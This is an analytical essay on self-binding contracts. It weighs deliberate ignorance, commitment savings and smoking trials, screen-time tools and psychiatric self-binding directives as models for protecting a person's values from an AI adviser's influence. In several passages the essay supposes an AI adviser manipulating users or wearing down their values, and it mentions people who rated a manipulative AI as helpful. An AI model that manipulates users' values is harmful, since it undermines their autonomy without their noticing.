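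As advice about what to value, adopting the tastes one expects to have later seems much less convincing than the matching principle for beliefs. The evening and morning forecasts are both about whether it will rain, and the morning one uses more data. Nothing similar makes Pierino's later taste in toys more accurate. Adopting it in advance would protect him from bad trades, but so would keeping his present taste and refusing to trade. If the rule applied to everyone, Verbeek's eleven-year-old Mark would have to start liking girls now because he is sure he will at sixteen.

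In *The Politics of the Self*, Lenman quotes the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who described consistency as partly a matter of not accepting now what we will later be unwilling to stand by. By this standard, if Ruth foresees that a year with the adviser will end her commitment to giving a tenth of her salary, that counts against giving it today. That can't be right if the commitment will end only because the adviser has worn it down.

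Later values also deserve some weight. A 25-year-old who doesn't care whether she is poor at 70 still has a reason to save. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, accepts that future reasons sometimes have authority in present deliberation, even though this is hard to explain if reasons are based on a person's desires. Expecting to be glad about a choice is weaker evidence for making it when the choice itself would produce the gladness. In her 2009 article on "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning, Elizabeth Harman argues that people can learn only a limited amount from the preferences that an experience such as having a child will give them.

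In a workable version for values, Ruth would give weight to the values she expects to reach by an endorsed change, and little or none to those she expects to reach by value drift. This leaves open which ways of changing are good, and the answer also affects whether the later self may override the contract.

The weight given to Ruth's new values can reverse the result. Suppose that at $q=0.9$, being convinced also changes her values, so that she now counts stopping as a gain of 10 whether or not the argument was sound. She has a 90% chance of being convinced, so listening is worth 9 by her new values and −3.6 by her present ones. If the two scales can be compared, listening is better when the new values get more than about 29% of the weight. The case for binding therefore depends on her having reasons to discount those values heavily, beyond the fact that her values changed.

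### Choosing not to know

People refuse information more often than Good's theorem would suggest. In *Homo Ignorans*, Hertwig and Engel (2016) define deliberate ignorance as the conscious choice not to seek or use knowledge, and they argue that it has important functions. According to the Max Planck Society's *Deliberate ignorance*, their essay opens with James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had his genome sequenced in 2007 but chose not to learn whether he carried a genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease.

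Watson's case doesn't help Ruth much. A person may refuse such news simply because it would be painful to live with, and then the information isn't free. *Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* separates people who don't want to know something from people who don't want to use it, for instance because they lack self-control. Ruth's motive is closer to the second. Neth describes a teacher who marks papers without seeing the names, because he might give too much weight to a student's earlier grade. He knows how much the earlier grade should count but doubts he would stick to that.

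Refusing to know can also make sense for someone who will interpret the information perfectly. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) models a person with time-inconsistent preferences who can consume something that affects her future welfare. She doesn't know how large the effect is, but can learn about it at no cost. The paper shows that she may stop learning before she knows the full answer, and that every such outcome is better for her than learning everything, at every date when she makes a decision.

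A woman knows that a drink will give her 6 units of pleasure tonight and either 8 or 20 units of discomfort tomorrow, with equal probability. This morning she thinks the drink isn't worth it in either case, but tonight she will give tomorrow's discomfort only half its weight. If she doesn't know how bad it will be, she will expect 14 units, count them as 7 and stay sober. If she learns that it will be only 8, she will count it as 4 and drink. The information is true and she understands it, but by her morning standards it leaves her worse off.

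Ruth could be in this position if she learned, correctly, that her charity achieves less than she had thought, though still enough to justify giving by her present standards. The news might make her cancel her payments on an evening when the car needs repairs. But Carrillo and Mariotti's result is about people who can't commit to what they will consume or learn later. If the woman could commit to not drinking tonight, she would have no need to stay ignorant. Similarly, if Ruth could commit to the payments, she could read about the charity freely.

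Refusing information can also be an excuse. In the *Strategic self-ignorance* experiment, 58% of people ignored free information about the calories in a meal, and those at risk ate significantly more as a result. *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* describes experiments in which many people looked up how their decision affected others only after they had made it, and some paid to remain ignorant. *You Oughta Know* argues that it is usually immoral to avoid knowledge that would motivate you to do what morality requires.

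These people used ignorance to make it easier to give in to temptation, whereas Ruth wants to use it to resist. That difference matters, but it doesn't justify blocking everything she might want to block. If her charity turned out to be harming the people it was meant to help, a contract that kept the news from her would let her go on thinking of herself as generous while they were being harmed.

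Refusal may also affect what other people send. In *Strategic ignorance and information design*, Taneva and Wiseman study people who can publicly commit not to look at signals a designer has prepared for them. They find that a designer who ignores their ability to do this may get very different results from those intended, even when trying to help. In the worked example $q$ is fixed, but a company whose users could credibly refuse to listen would have some reason to lower $q$.

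### Epistemic learned helplessness

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the writer Scott Alexander (2019) defends a way of resisting persuasion that needs no contract. A friend had complained that many people lack the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning that they don't accept a conclusion even after someone has proved it to them. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that teaching people this skill would be a terrible idea. If someone has a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was completely different from what mainstream historians believe, he would prefer not to hear it. If he has to hear it, he will grant that it makes complete sense and keep his old opinion.

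Alexander justifies his stubbornness in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* by arguing that when false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence that it is true. This is the row of the table where $q=0.9$. Ruth is then equally likely to be convinced whether or not the argument is sound, so after being convinced she should still give it a 0.3 chance of being sound. Conditionalization therefore requires Alexander's stubbornness in that case, and someone who can manage it gets the perfect updater's result without being bound. A contract is for people who agree with him in advance but expect to give in anyway.

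His reasoning applies only where sound and unsound arguments are about equally convincing. That may well be true for an amateur reading about the Bronze Age, but it isn't for Ruth on drug interactions, where she would lose a great deal by ignoring good arguments. She can also judge an argument by more than how convincing it sounds. She can check its factual claims, show it to someone who disagrees, or see whether it still seems good in a month, and any of these could raise or lower her confidence even if her first reaction was worthless. If she refused to be persuaded by any argument, she would also keep all her existing beliefs, including those she had picked up by equally unreliable means.

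### Is refusing to listen dogmatic?

An obvious objection is that Ruth is just protecting her opinions from criticism. Saul Kripke devised a paradox that shows how tempting this can be, and Gilbert Harman published it in *Thought*. As *The Kripke-Harman Dogmatism Paradox* (2011) sets it out, a person who knows that something is true also knows that any evidence against it is misleading, because it is evidence against a truth. She should disregard evidence she knows is misleading. So once she knows something, it seems she may disregard all future evidence against it.

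The standard solution to the dogmatism paradox is that knowledge can be lost. A person who knows a claim today also knows that any evidence against it would be misleading. But if strong contrary evidence arrives tomorrow, she may no longer know the claim, and then she can't use what she knew today to dismiss the evidence as misleading.

Kripke saw that the standard solution leaves part of the puzzle unsolved. It explains why she may not ignore contrary evidence once she has it, but not why she shouldn't resolve today, while she still has her knowledge, to avoid such evidence. That resolution looks very much like a Ulysses contract.

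Ruth's best reply is that her reasoning doesn't assume she is right. Dogmatists infer that evidence is misleading because it conflicts with what they know, so they would refuse it however reliable the source was. Ruth grants that the argument has a 0.3 chance of being sound, and refuses to hear it because this source would too often convince her of something specious. At $q=0.2$ she should listen, even though she thinks the argument is probably wrong. She would have the same reason to refuse an equally unreliable source that urged her to give more.

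This reply is weaker for people who are very sure of themselves. If Ruth gives the argument a probability $p$ of being sound, with the other numbers unchanged, the break-even value of $q$ is

$$\frac{0.9\,p}{1-p}$$

At $p=0.3$ this is 0.386, but at $p=0.05$ it is only about 0.047. Someone who is 95% sure that any argument against her is specious will therefore have reason to refuse almost any adviser, and if she refuses them all, she may never learn that she was overconfident. The calculation doesn't prevent this, because she supplies the numbers herself and may think an adviser unreliable simply because it disagrees with her. Ruth could reduce that risk by estimating $q$ from the adviser's record on questions where she has no stake, and by asking a friend who thinks she gives too much to estimate $p$.

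## Do self-imposed restrictions hold?

Self-imposed restrictions help some people, but most people who are offered one decline, and many who accept don't keep to it. In field trials of savings accounts and smoking contracts, people who were offered one did better on average than those who were not, even though most who signed broke the terms or stopped taking part. These trials studied temptation rather than persuasion, so only some of their lessons apply to a contract against AI influence.

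### Locked savings accounts

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes the best-known trial. A rural bank in the Philippines offered 710 current and former clients an account from which they could not withdraw money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction was the main attraction. The bank made exceptions only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. Of the 710 clients, 202 (about 28%) opened an account.

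After a year, people offered the new account, including those who turned it down, had increased their savings at the bank by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group. That was 81% of the average client's previous balance. People usually quote this figure, but the increase was significant only at the 10% level. Marketers had also encouraged a third group to save without offering them the account. Average savings rose more among people offered the account than in this third group, but the difference could have been due to chance. The results were more favourable on a measure that gives less weight to a few large savers. People offered the account were 6.4 percentage points more likely than the third group to increase their savings by over a fifth.

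Half of the accounts never received a deposit after the first one. The contract stopped clients from taking money out but did not make them put any in, and only two clients set up automatic transfers. Of the 62 people who chose a target amount, six reached it within the year. But clients left the money in 109 of the 110 target-date accounts that matured.

In *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* (2006), the same economists report that after two and a half years the increase in savings had shrunk to 33% and was no longer statistically significant. Even among the keenest savers, most did not use the account again after the first year. The paper also shows that the account gave married women more say in household decisions, so some clients may have wanted protection from their relatives' demands as much as from their own impulses. Take-up is therefore an imperfect measure of how many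 people distrust themselves.

### Deposits that smokers could lose

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a contract with a penalty. Smokers in the Philippines deposited money in an account that paid no interest, and after six months they took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and the bank gave it to charity if they failed or did not turn up. Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11%) signed. By the end, those who signed had deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly the cost of six months of cigarettes.

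Two-thirds of those who signed failed the test. But a year after the offer, when the researchers gave everyone a surprise test with no deposits at stake, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. Between 9% and 15% of the control group passed, depending on how one counts people who were not tested. So a six-month contract seems to have helped some people stop smoking for longer than it lasted. Karlan was president of a company that sells commitment contracts online and Zinman advised it, as both disclosed.

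Convenience greatly increased take-up. About 12% of smokers signed when a bank employee came every week to collect the deposits, compared with 4% when they had to go to a branch. The visits may also have put some social pressure on clients to continue. Another group of smokers was offered wallet-sized pictures of the harm smoking does. Nearly everyone accepted one, but a year later only 6% said they were actively using it to avoid smoking, and Giné and colleagues found little evidence that the pictures helped anyone quit. Ruth could probably accept a warning label on her adviser and ignore it just as easily.

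### Penalties that were too weak

The savers in Ashraf's trial could not withdraw their money, but they did not have to deposit any. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested an account meant to fix this. She gave 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines a personal savings plan and an ordinary account containing 100 pesos. She then offered half of them a contract to make fixed deposits every week or two. If they defaulted, they would pay a penalty to charity, in an amount they had chosen themselves. She offered another quarter the locked account from the earlier trial and gave the rest nothing more.

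People offered the contract with regular deposits had saved 429 pesos more than the control group by the date of their savings goal, on average 130 days later. People offered the locked account had saved 148 pesos more, which John notes closely replicates the earlier result. Requiring deposits worked much better on average than restricting withdrawals. But only 27% of people offered the contract accepted it, and 55% of them defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came straight after the account was opened, so most of those who defaulted lost money and gained almost no savings.

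Some clients may have defaulted because they fell ill or lost work. John doubts that such bad luck explains most of the defaults, because most clients either stopped immediately or completed the whole plan, and random misfortunes would probably have made more people stop partway through. She thinks it more likely that those who defaulted had chosen penalties too small to make them save. She also considers whether the marketers had talked people into signing, which could also happen when an AI adviser recommends a contract.

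Low follow-through is common. John compiled results from earlier trials, and the table shows a selection of them with her own.

| Commitment | Share who accepted | Share of those who followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Savings locked until a goal is met | 28% | 10% reached a target amount within a year |
| Tax refund promised to a locked account | 37% | 43% deposited it |
| Regular deposits with a self-chosen penalty | 27% | 45% completed the plan |
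| Savings lost if a nicotine test is failed | 11% | 34% passed |
| Money lost after 14 days without a gym visit | 12% | 63% never missed 14 days |
| Preventive doctor's visits paid for in advance | 14% | 34% attended at least one |
| Payments that depend on a sober breath test | 32–49% | 63% passed |

John warns against equating failure to meet a contract's terms with harm, because people may gain from trying. Several of the smokers who failed their test said they had at least spent less on cigarettes. In a more recent trial of HIV testing in Malawi, which Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues published in 2025, a substantial share of the people who chose contracts with a deposit lost it. J-PAL (2021), a research centre that studies anti-poverty programmes, reviewed twelve randomised evaluations of commitment savings and concluded that no single design suits everyone.

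### Misjudging one's later conduct

Economists call people sophisticated if they correctly predict their own lapses and naive if they don't expect to lapse at all. Most people are probably somewhere in between. John calls them partially sophisticated, meaning that they know they have a problem but underestimate it.

Suppose that saving costs a person $c$ today and brings a benefit $b$ later. When the day comes, she will give later benefits only a fraction $\beta$ of their full weight. If she has agreed to pay a penalty $P$ for not saving, she will save only if

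$$P \geq c-\beta b$$

She has to choose $P$ in advance, using her estimate $\hat\beta$ of how patient she will be. If she picks the smallest penalty that seems sufficient, it will fall short by $(\hat\beta-\beta)b$.

For example, suppose the cost is 10, the benefit is 15 and the true $\beta$ is 0.5. On the day, the benefit will feel like 7.5, so a person needs a penalty of at least 2.5 to make her save. A sophisticated person chooses 2.5, saves, and never pays it. Someone who thinks her $\beta$ is 0.6 expects the benefit to feel like 9 and chooses a penalty of 1. Because 7.5 plus 1 is less than 10, she doesn't save, and she loses the penalty. Someone who thinks her $\beta$ is 0.8 sees no need for a contract. She doesn't save either, but she pays no penalty, so a little self-knowledge can leave a person worse off than none.

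The obvious remedy is a larger penalty than seems necessary. That costs her nothing if she saves, but it costs her more if she loses her job and can't. This may be why the people in John's trial who seemed most aware of their own inconsistency were less likely to sign. Those who did sign chose higher penalties and defaulted less. John measured awareness indirectly, by combining people's choices between earlier and later rewards with their reports of how tempted they felt, so this evidence is only suggestive. Ashraf and her colleagues had found that women whose survey answers showed such inconsistency were more likely to open the locked account, but they did not measure whether the women were aware of it.

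The smokers' forecasts also suggest overconfidence. Before the offer, 74% of those who later signed said they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who declined. Only about a third of the signers passed the test. People who sign contracts may be more motivated than others but still misjudge what the contract needs to contain.

Smokers can learn from past attempts to quit. Ruth has missed a payment to her charity before, so she has some idea of how she behaves when money is short. But she has never spent a year with an AI adviser, and if an earlier adviser had changed her values, she might not have noticed. The people who rated a manipulative AI as helpful had no reason to think their judgement had failed, so the experience would not have taught them to choose a stronger contract next time.

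### Limits on phones and software

A contract that restricts Ruth's use of an adviser would resemble a limit on screen time more than a savings account, and screens are especially hard to resist. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which people said they failed to resist media, such as television and social media, 76% of the time, compared with about 30% for smoking and alcohol.

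Limits on phone use can nevertheless work without money at stake. In an experiment published in 2022, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave some of them an app that let them set daily limits for their other apps. Over twelve weeks, this group cut its use of social media and similar apps by about 16%. Participants also tended to underestimate their future use of these apps, as one would expect of people who are partly naive.

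Hundreds of digital tools now help people restrict their own use of technology. According to Lukoff and colleagues, a review of 367 such tools by Lyngs and others found that about half of those for the Chrome browser removed or hid distracting features, such as Facebook's news feed, and about 60% of those in Google's app store blocked apps. Other tools make distracting apps tedious to open. LocknType, for example, requires people to type an arbitrary string of digits first.

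Studies have generally found that stricter tools reduce screen time more. Apple's Screen Time lets people dismiss a limit by tapping a button, so they easily tolerate it but often ignore it. Freedom, which blocks websites with no way to override it, is more effective while it is running but may frustrate people enough that they stop using it. HabitLab users tended to begin with demanding restrictions and gradually switch to easier ones, while still hoping to return to the harder ones.

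The best level of strictness therefore depends on how long people will put up with it. In a hypothetical example, if a strict block cuts a person's use by 60% but she uninstalls it after a month, her use over the year falls by 5%. A mild limit that cuts her use by 15% and stays in place all year reduces it three times as much. The comparison is less simple for influence on values, because an adviser might have most of its influence in a few conversations that a mild limit allows.

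Strict blocks also remove things that people want to keep. Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users about how they wanted to change their use, and only 37% of their goals were about spending less time on it. About half concerned what they watched, such as seeing more educational videos or fewer recommended ones. A time limit doesn't help with those goals. Ruth similarly wants help with school forms and household budgets, but not regular remarks about what she deserves.

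Lukoff and colleagues built SwitchTube as a compromise. The app shows YouTube videos in two modes. Focus mode opens on a search bar and hides recommendations, while Explore mode opens on an endless list of popular videos and plays the next one automatically. For three weeks, 46 people who wanted to change their YouTube habits used the app, spending one week in each mode and a final week when they could switch freely.

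People rated the version with the switch highest for supporting their personal goals. On a scale from 1 to 7, its median rating was 5.3, compared with 4.8 for Focus mode and 4.3 for Explore mode, although the difference between the switch and Focus mode could have been chance. People still used Focus mode when they were free to leave it, and many searched there for something specific before turning on recommendations. The default also strongly affected what they watched. In a week of Explore mode, the median participant watched six videos from the homepage recommendations, compared with one in Focus mode, where recommendations were off unless people turned them on.

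This is weak evidence that a contract can be both flexible and effective. The researchers deliberately made Explore mode worse than YouTube by adding the word "viral" to every search, and the version with the switch always came last, when people knew the app best. Focus mode did not reduce viewing. The median participant spent 145 minutes a week in it, compared with 117 in Explore mode. Lukoff and colleagues acknowledge that a mode people can leave without penalty lacks the main feature of a commitment device. They think it worked because it kept distractions out of sight, so people had less to resist. A similar mode might help Ruth with remarks she never asked for, but she could turn them back on if she came to want them.

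### What carries over to AI influence

Take-up of contracts against AI influence would probably be low too. Most smokers and savers declined a contract even when offered one at their door or in the street, and they already knew that smoking is harmful or that they saved too little. Fewer people are likely to worry that a helpful adviser will change their values. Those who do sign may already be careful. The smokers who signed were more likely than the others to be avoiding places that made them want a cigarette. Such contracts may therefore help a cautious minority and do little for everyone else.

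Weak penalties are likely to be an even bigger problem. In the savings example, the person still believes on the day that saving is worth 15, so a penalty of only 2.5 makes up for her impatience. If an adviser had persuaded her that the benefit was worth nothing, she would need a penalty of 10, the full cost of saving. Ruth would likewise need a penalty about as large as her donation each time one is due. People rarely choose penalties that large. Nine out of ten smokers opened their accounts with the minimum deposit, worth about a dollar. A penalty as large as her donation would also punish Ruth if a good argument persuaded her to stop.

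Restricting her exposure would need much less force, at least at first. If Ruth decides not to discuss her giving with the adviser, she will probably still agree with that rule in the first few weeks. She might break it because she is tired and the adviser is already open on her phone, but that is an ordinary lapse, which phone limits address. The evidence from phones is therefore most useful early in the year, before her values have had time to change. The high rate of immediate defaults in John's trial also suggests checking within days whether a contract is working.

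It is harder to predict whether people would switch to another product. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. Ashraf and her colleagues found after one year that the locked accounts had not displaced savings held elsewhere. Lukoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which restricting one platform did not shift people's time to others, though they did not measure this for SwitchTube. But AI advisers may be easier to replace than either. Someone who blocks Facebook can't find the same friends on another site, but someone who blocks one AI adviser can ask another for help with a letter within a minute. A contract that names a single product is therefore easy to evade, even unintentionally.

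The trials' measures of success transfer worst to AI influence on values. In the SwitchTube study, people rated their own satisfaction and how well the app had served their goals. Those ratings are reasonable for someone who wants to watch fewer silly videos and will still want that next month, but they don't work for someone whose values have changed, since she may be satisfied whether or not the restriction worked.

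Nicotine tests and bank balances are objective, but they show whether a contract worked only because the smoker wanted to quit and the saver wanted to save. Ruth's donations would be just as easy to check, but they would not show whether her contract had worked. She would have got what she wanted if she stopped giving after hearing a sound argument, but not if she kept giving only because no sound argument could reach her. A suitable trial, unlike any of these, would have to expose people to both sound and specious arguments, with and without a contract, and count how often each kind changed what they did.

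## What has psychiatry learned from patients who bind themselves?

Many people with bipolar disorder would like to bind themselves, and Dutch law has let patients do so since 2008, but few have done it. The trial evidence covers documents that only record a patient's wishes, so it doesn't show whether binding works. Psychiatry is still the closest model for a contract against AI influence, because patients who bind themselves expect their judgement to change and ask other people to overrule them when it does.

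### How a self-binding directive works

*Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (Standing and Lawlor, 2019) retells the story of Lucy, a professor of microbiology with paranoid schizophrenia. Medication keeps her well, but after a long spell without symptoms she sometimes decides she no longer needs it and stops taking it. She grows distrustful, then paranoid, and begins to hear voices. She disappears and lives on the streets until the police arrest her and take her to an emergency room. Doctors restart the medication, she goes back to work, and some time later it happens again.

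Standing and Lawlor call the period between health and relapse "spiralling". Treatment at this stage may prevent the relapse, but many spiralling patients still pass the legal test of competence, so doctors have to let them refuse it. By the time the law lets doctors overrule a patient, she may have spent her savings or hurt people she loves.

A self-binding directive is a psychiatric Ulysses contract, in which a patient consents in advance to involuntary admission and treatment under conditions she has specified. Lucy would write hers with her psychiatrist while she was well. She would list the warning signs she knows from earlier relapses, such as skipped medication and suspicion of her colleagues, and name the treatment she wants and the longest it may last. She would choose a friend or relative to watch for the signs and report them, and specify who decides whether the directive's conditions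 have been met. She would also set out when treatment must stop, when the directive expires, and how she can change or withdraw it.

The German study *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that a patient can write and sign an ordinary psychiatric advance directive alone, whereas a self-binding directive also needs the signature of someone from the treatment team. Unlike with other advance statements, the patient also can't revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it. If Lucy could cancel hers by refusing treatment in the emergency room, it would fail in the one situation it was for.

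### The Dutch law

Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) compare three jurisdictions in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, and only the Netherlands has explicit legal provisions for these documents. Dutch law requires the patient to be at least 16 and to have mental capacity, meaning that she can make treatment decisions based on her own values and preferences. An independent doctor must confirm her capacity. The document must include, among other things, the conditions for treatment, the maximum duration of treatment and a contact person. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, note that Dutch law imposes none of these requirements on other advance directives.

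The patient's own clinician can't enforce the directive alone. A second, independent psychiatrist must review the case, and a judge must authorise the treatment. According to *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, a judge who authorises compulsory care must find that the patient has a mental disorder, that it creates a risk of harm, and that the proposed care is a proportionate last resort.

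This procedure can take more than four weeks, which is far too slow for a document meant to stop a relapse early. A draft reform on internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch government's consultation site, would let the responsible clinician begin temporary compulsory care once a petition has reached the court. The case would have to meet both the directive's conditions and the general criteria for compulsory care. The reform would make early treatment more realistic, but a patient could then be treated against her will before a judge had checked whether the directive's conditions had actually been met.

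To change or revoke a Dutch self-binding directive, a patient has to meet the same conditions as when she made it. She can therefore revoke it only while she has capacity, by going through the procedure again, but she doesn't have to persuade anyone that the directive was a mistake.

A Dutch interview study, also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that completion rates for directives under the law have remained very low and that clinicians rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one. Patients and professionals in the three countries told researchers that many people don't know the option exists, that patients get little help drafting a directive, and that the document may be unavailable in a crisis. As with the savings and smoking contracts, take-up is low even among people who know from experience how a lapse harms them.

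German law allows the opposite kind of binding. A German patient can refuse psychiatric treatment in advance, and doctors must respect this even if she is later committed to hospital. But she can't set conditions under which they must treat her despite her later objections. She can revoke her directive without formalities, which Gloeckler and colleagues find sensible because changing her mind would usually mean accepting care. Ruth's contract would keep something away from her, like a German directive, and be hard to revoke, like a Dutch one, a combination that neither country's rules offer psychiatric patients.

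### Advance choice documents in England and Wales

The Mental Health Act 2025, which amends the 1983 Act for England and Wales, received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025. It provides for advance choice documents, in which people record what they would want if they later lacked capacity and faced detention or inpatient treatment. The Act's provisions on *Help and information for patients* require people to have capacity when they make the statement.

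These documents are advisory. According to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026), health bodies will have to tell people at risk of detention about them, and clinicians will have to consider them. A joint committee had recommended a statutory right to such a document, but Parliament did not create one. NHS Providers, which represents health service organisations, says clinicians who decide not to follow a document will need to give a reason. That gives the patient's earlier wishes some weight, but Lucy still could not use the document to compel her doctors to treat her.

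The new duties did not start immediately. *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025*, a notice on a mental health law forum, lists the sections that took effect at Royal Assent and those due on 18 February 2026, and neither list includes the section on advance choice documents. RCNi's *How will the new Mental Health Act affect healthcare?* reports that some organisations have begun to introduce the documents anyway, but that embedding the whole Act will probably take eight to ten years.

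Scholten and colleagues describe another route, which relies on older legislation. A patient writes a request in advance to be assessed and admitted if she later shows particular symptoms and has probably lost capacity. Two doctors and a specialist social worker must still agree that admission is necessary, but they can use her request in deciding. The request does not bind them, and it may be most useful for getting professionals to assess her sooner.

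### What patients think

The largest study of patients' views is *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021). In 2017, the researchers asked people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK whether it was a good idea for a person to have an advance care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it" during an episode of illness. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 77% said yes, 13% were undecided and 10% said no.

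The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 people gave in writing. The table shows how many people in each group mentioned each reason. Some people gave more than one.

| Reason | In favour (463 people) | Undecided (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Thinking during illness can be valid | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical problems with writing or using a directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |
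| Harm to rights, respect or autonomy | under 1% | 19% | 40% |

Supporters often drew on their own past episodes. One, who already used such an arrangement, wrote that giving staff permission to detain them "gives back the power to me". Another described coming out of episodes extraordinarily grateful not to have died by suicide, although suicidal thoughts seemed like true desires whenever they returned.

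Some opponents drew a different lesson from their illness. One described being happy and productive when manic, and making important progress in life that would be impossible in hospital. This person expected a psychiatrist to press for a directive that covered mania as well as depression. Even people with the same diagnosis, then, disagree about which states of mind a contract should guard against.

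The 77% figure is probably too high for patients in general. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and those interested in advance planning were more likely to answer. The question also opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. But supporters understood what self-binding could involve at least as well as opponents did, since 36% of supporters had been detained involuntarily, compared with 25% of opponents.

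### Trials of advance statements

*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland et al., 2022) reports a French trial of 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, all of whom had already been through a compulsory admission. The researchers randomly assigned half to write an advance directive and half to receive usual care.

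According to the trial's protocol, *Psychiatric advance directives for people living with schizophrenia*, participants came from seven hospitals in Lyon, Marseille and Paris. A specially trained peer support worker helped each person in the first group to describe a crisis plan and their wishes in case they lost capacity. The peer worker also invited them to nominate a healthcare agent and to share the document with that agent and their psychiatrist. Participants who had this help had significantly fewer compulsory admissions than the control group.

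The trial is good evidence for planning ahead with someone's help. But the participants only wrote down their wishes, which does not authorise doctors to overrule a patient, so the trial did not test binding. It also combined the document with a peer worker's support, so the conversations may have helped as much as the writing.

Earlier trials leave the same gap. Tinland and colleagues cite systematic reviews of randomised trials in which psychiatric advance statements reduced compulsory admissions more than any other intervention. *Psychiatric advance directives facilitated by peer workers among people with mental illness*, an economic evaluation of the French trial, distinguishes two kinds of advance statement. Advance directives emphasise their legal status, while joint crisis plans differ in legal force and in who takes part, but neither is an agreement to be overruled. Gergel and colleagues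 searched the literature on self-binding directives in 2020 and found legal and ethical analysis and three very small interview surveys.

A trial of binding would also need a different measure of success. A patient may write a self-binding directive so that she will be compulsorily admitted early enough to protect her job or her marriage. Counting that admission as a failure would make the directive look worse the more faithfully doctors followed it. Researchers would need to ask patients after they recovered whether the intervention had protected what they wanted protected.

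### Overruling a patient who is still competent

Standing and Lawlor defend honouring a Ulysses contract while a spiralling patient still passes the usual test of competence. This is more controversial than overruling a patient who has lost the capacity to decide, which is fairly easy to defend. They give four reasons, which they want readers to weigh together.

Competence comes in degrees, so a patient can be more competent when she writes her contract than when she refuses treatment, even if she passes the test for competence both times. Doctors could compare her competence on the two occasions, or require more competence than usual from any patient who wants to overturn a contract.

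Standing and Lawlor also argue that the contract can protect what matters most to the patient. They take this idea from the surgeon Atul Gawande's work on dying patients, who often care more about their relationships and principles than about living longer. When a patient has made two conflicting decisions while competent, Standing and Lawlor would ask which one better fits what the patient finds meaningful.

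They also argue that the interference would be temporary. If a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him, it is permissible to stop him and find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does, and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go. Doctors may not know whether a patient has changed her mind or her illness is getting worse, so they could treat her until she is stable and then let her keep, change or cancel the contract.

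Finally, Standing and Lawlor argue that doctors can wrong a patient by doing nothing. They accept that causing harm is generally worse than allowing it, but not always. A father who deliberately starves his baby, for example, is no better than one who smothers her. A doctor has a duty of care to a vulnerable patient who foresaw this situation and asked for help with it, so ignoring her contract could be neglect.

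To identify a real change of mind, they compare two versions of a patient called Jack. In one, he makes an appointment and explains that he wants to cancel his contract. In the other, the police have arrested him, a friend says he has stopped taking his medication, and he tells the psychiatrist that he is fine. Following the philosopher Ryan Spellecy, they would ask whether Jack has rationally reconsidered his plan, without judging his decision.

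They propose strict safeguards. The patient must start the process herself, free of pressure, and must have relapsed before. She may commit herself only to treatment that has already worked for her. A psychiatrist and a trustworthy third party help her word the contract, and a medical-legal body approves it. The contract includes her reasons, limits how long treatment can last, and is reviewed often. She could also state how much physical restraint she would accept, and doctors would have to abandon the contract if treating her required more.

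The argument about temporary interference seems the strongest, because it requires only that nobody can yet tell whether the refusal is genuine. The argument about degrees of competence fits less well with what patients report. Most of Gergel's respondents described a definite shift into distorted thinking and seemed to assume that doctors would act only after it. But they may have been thinking of full episodes, while Standing and Lawlor are concerned with the weeks before one. The appeal to what matters most depends on the contract still correctly describing what matters most to the patient, which is in dispute if the patient's values have changed.

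### The case against

Enforcing a contract may mean holding down and medicating someone who understands what is happening and objects. That can be traumatic even if she once agreed to it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants to abolish involuntary treatment. In its view, denying people legal capacity because their decision-making is impaired is discriminatory. The committee also supports advance planning, and Gergel and colleagues suggest that a self-binding directive is a way of exercising legal capacity. An opponent could reply that in most of medicine, a patient can withdraw her consent even if she gave it in writing.

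Patients may also sign under pressure. One respondent in the survey had a controlling family and feared being bound by a directive forever. Involving a relative in the drafting protects some patients, but for others that relative is the person they most need protection from, so Scholten and colleagues also suggest a neutral party, such as a peer support worker.

Misjudged triggers could be common even if the warning signs are fairly accurate. Suppose, as an illustration, that 2% of a patient's weeks lead into a relapse, and that her signs appear in 90% of those weeks and 5% of all others. The probability that she is relapsing when the signs appear is

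$$\frac{0.02\times 0.9}{0.02\times 0.9+0.98\times 0.05}\approx 0.27$$

Nearly three in four alarms would be false. If an independent psychiatrist then confirmed 90% of the true alarms and only 10% of the false ones, 77% of the confirmed alarms would be true, but almost a quarter of the interventions would still be mistakes. Standing and Lawlor think there is only a small chance of treating someone against a genuine change of mind. Whether they are right depends on rates like these.

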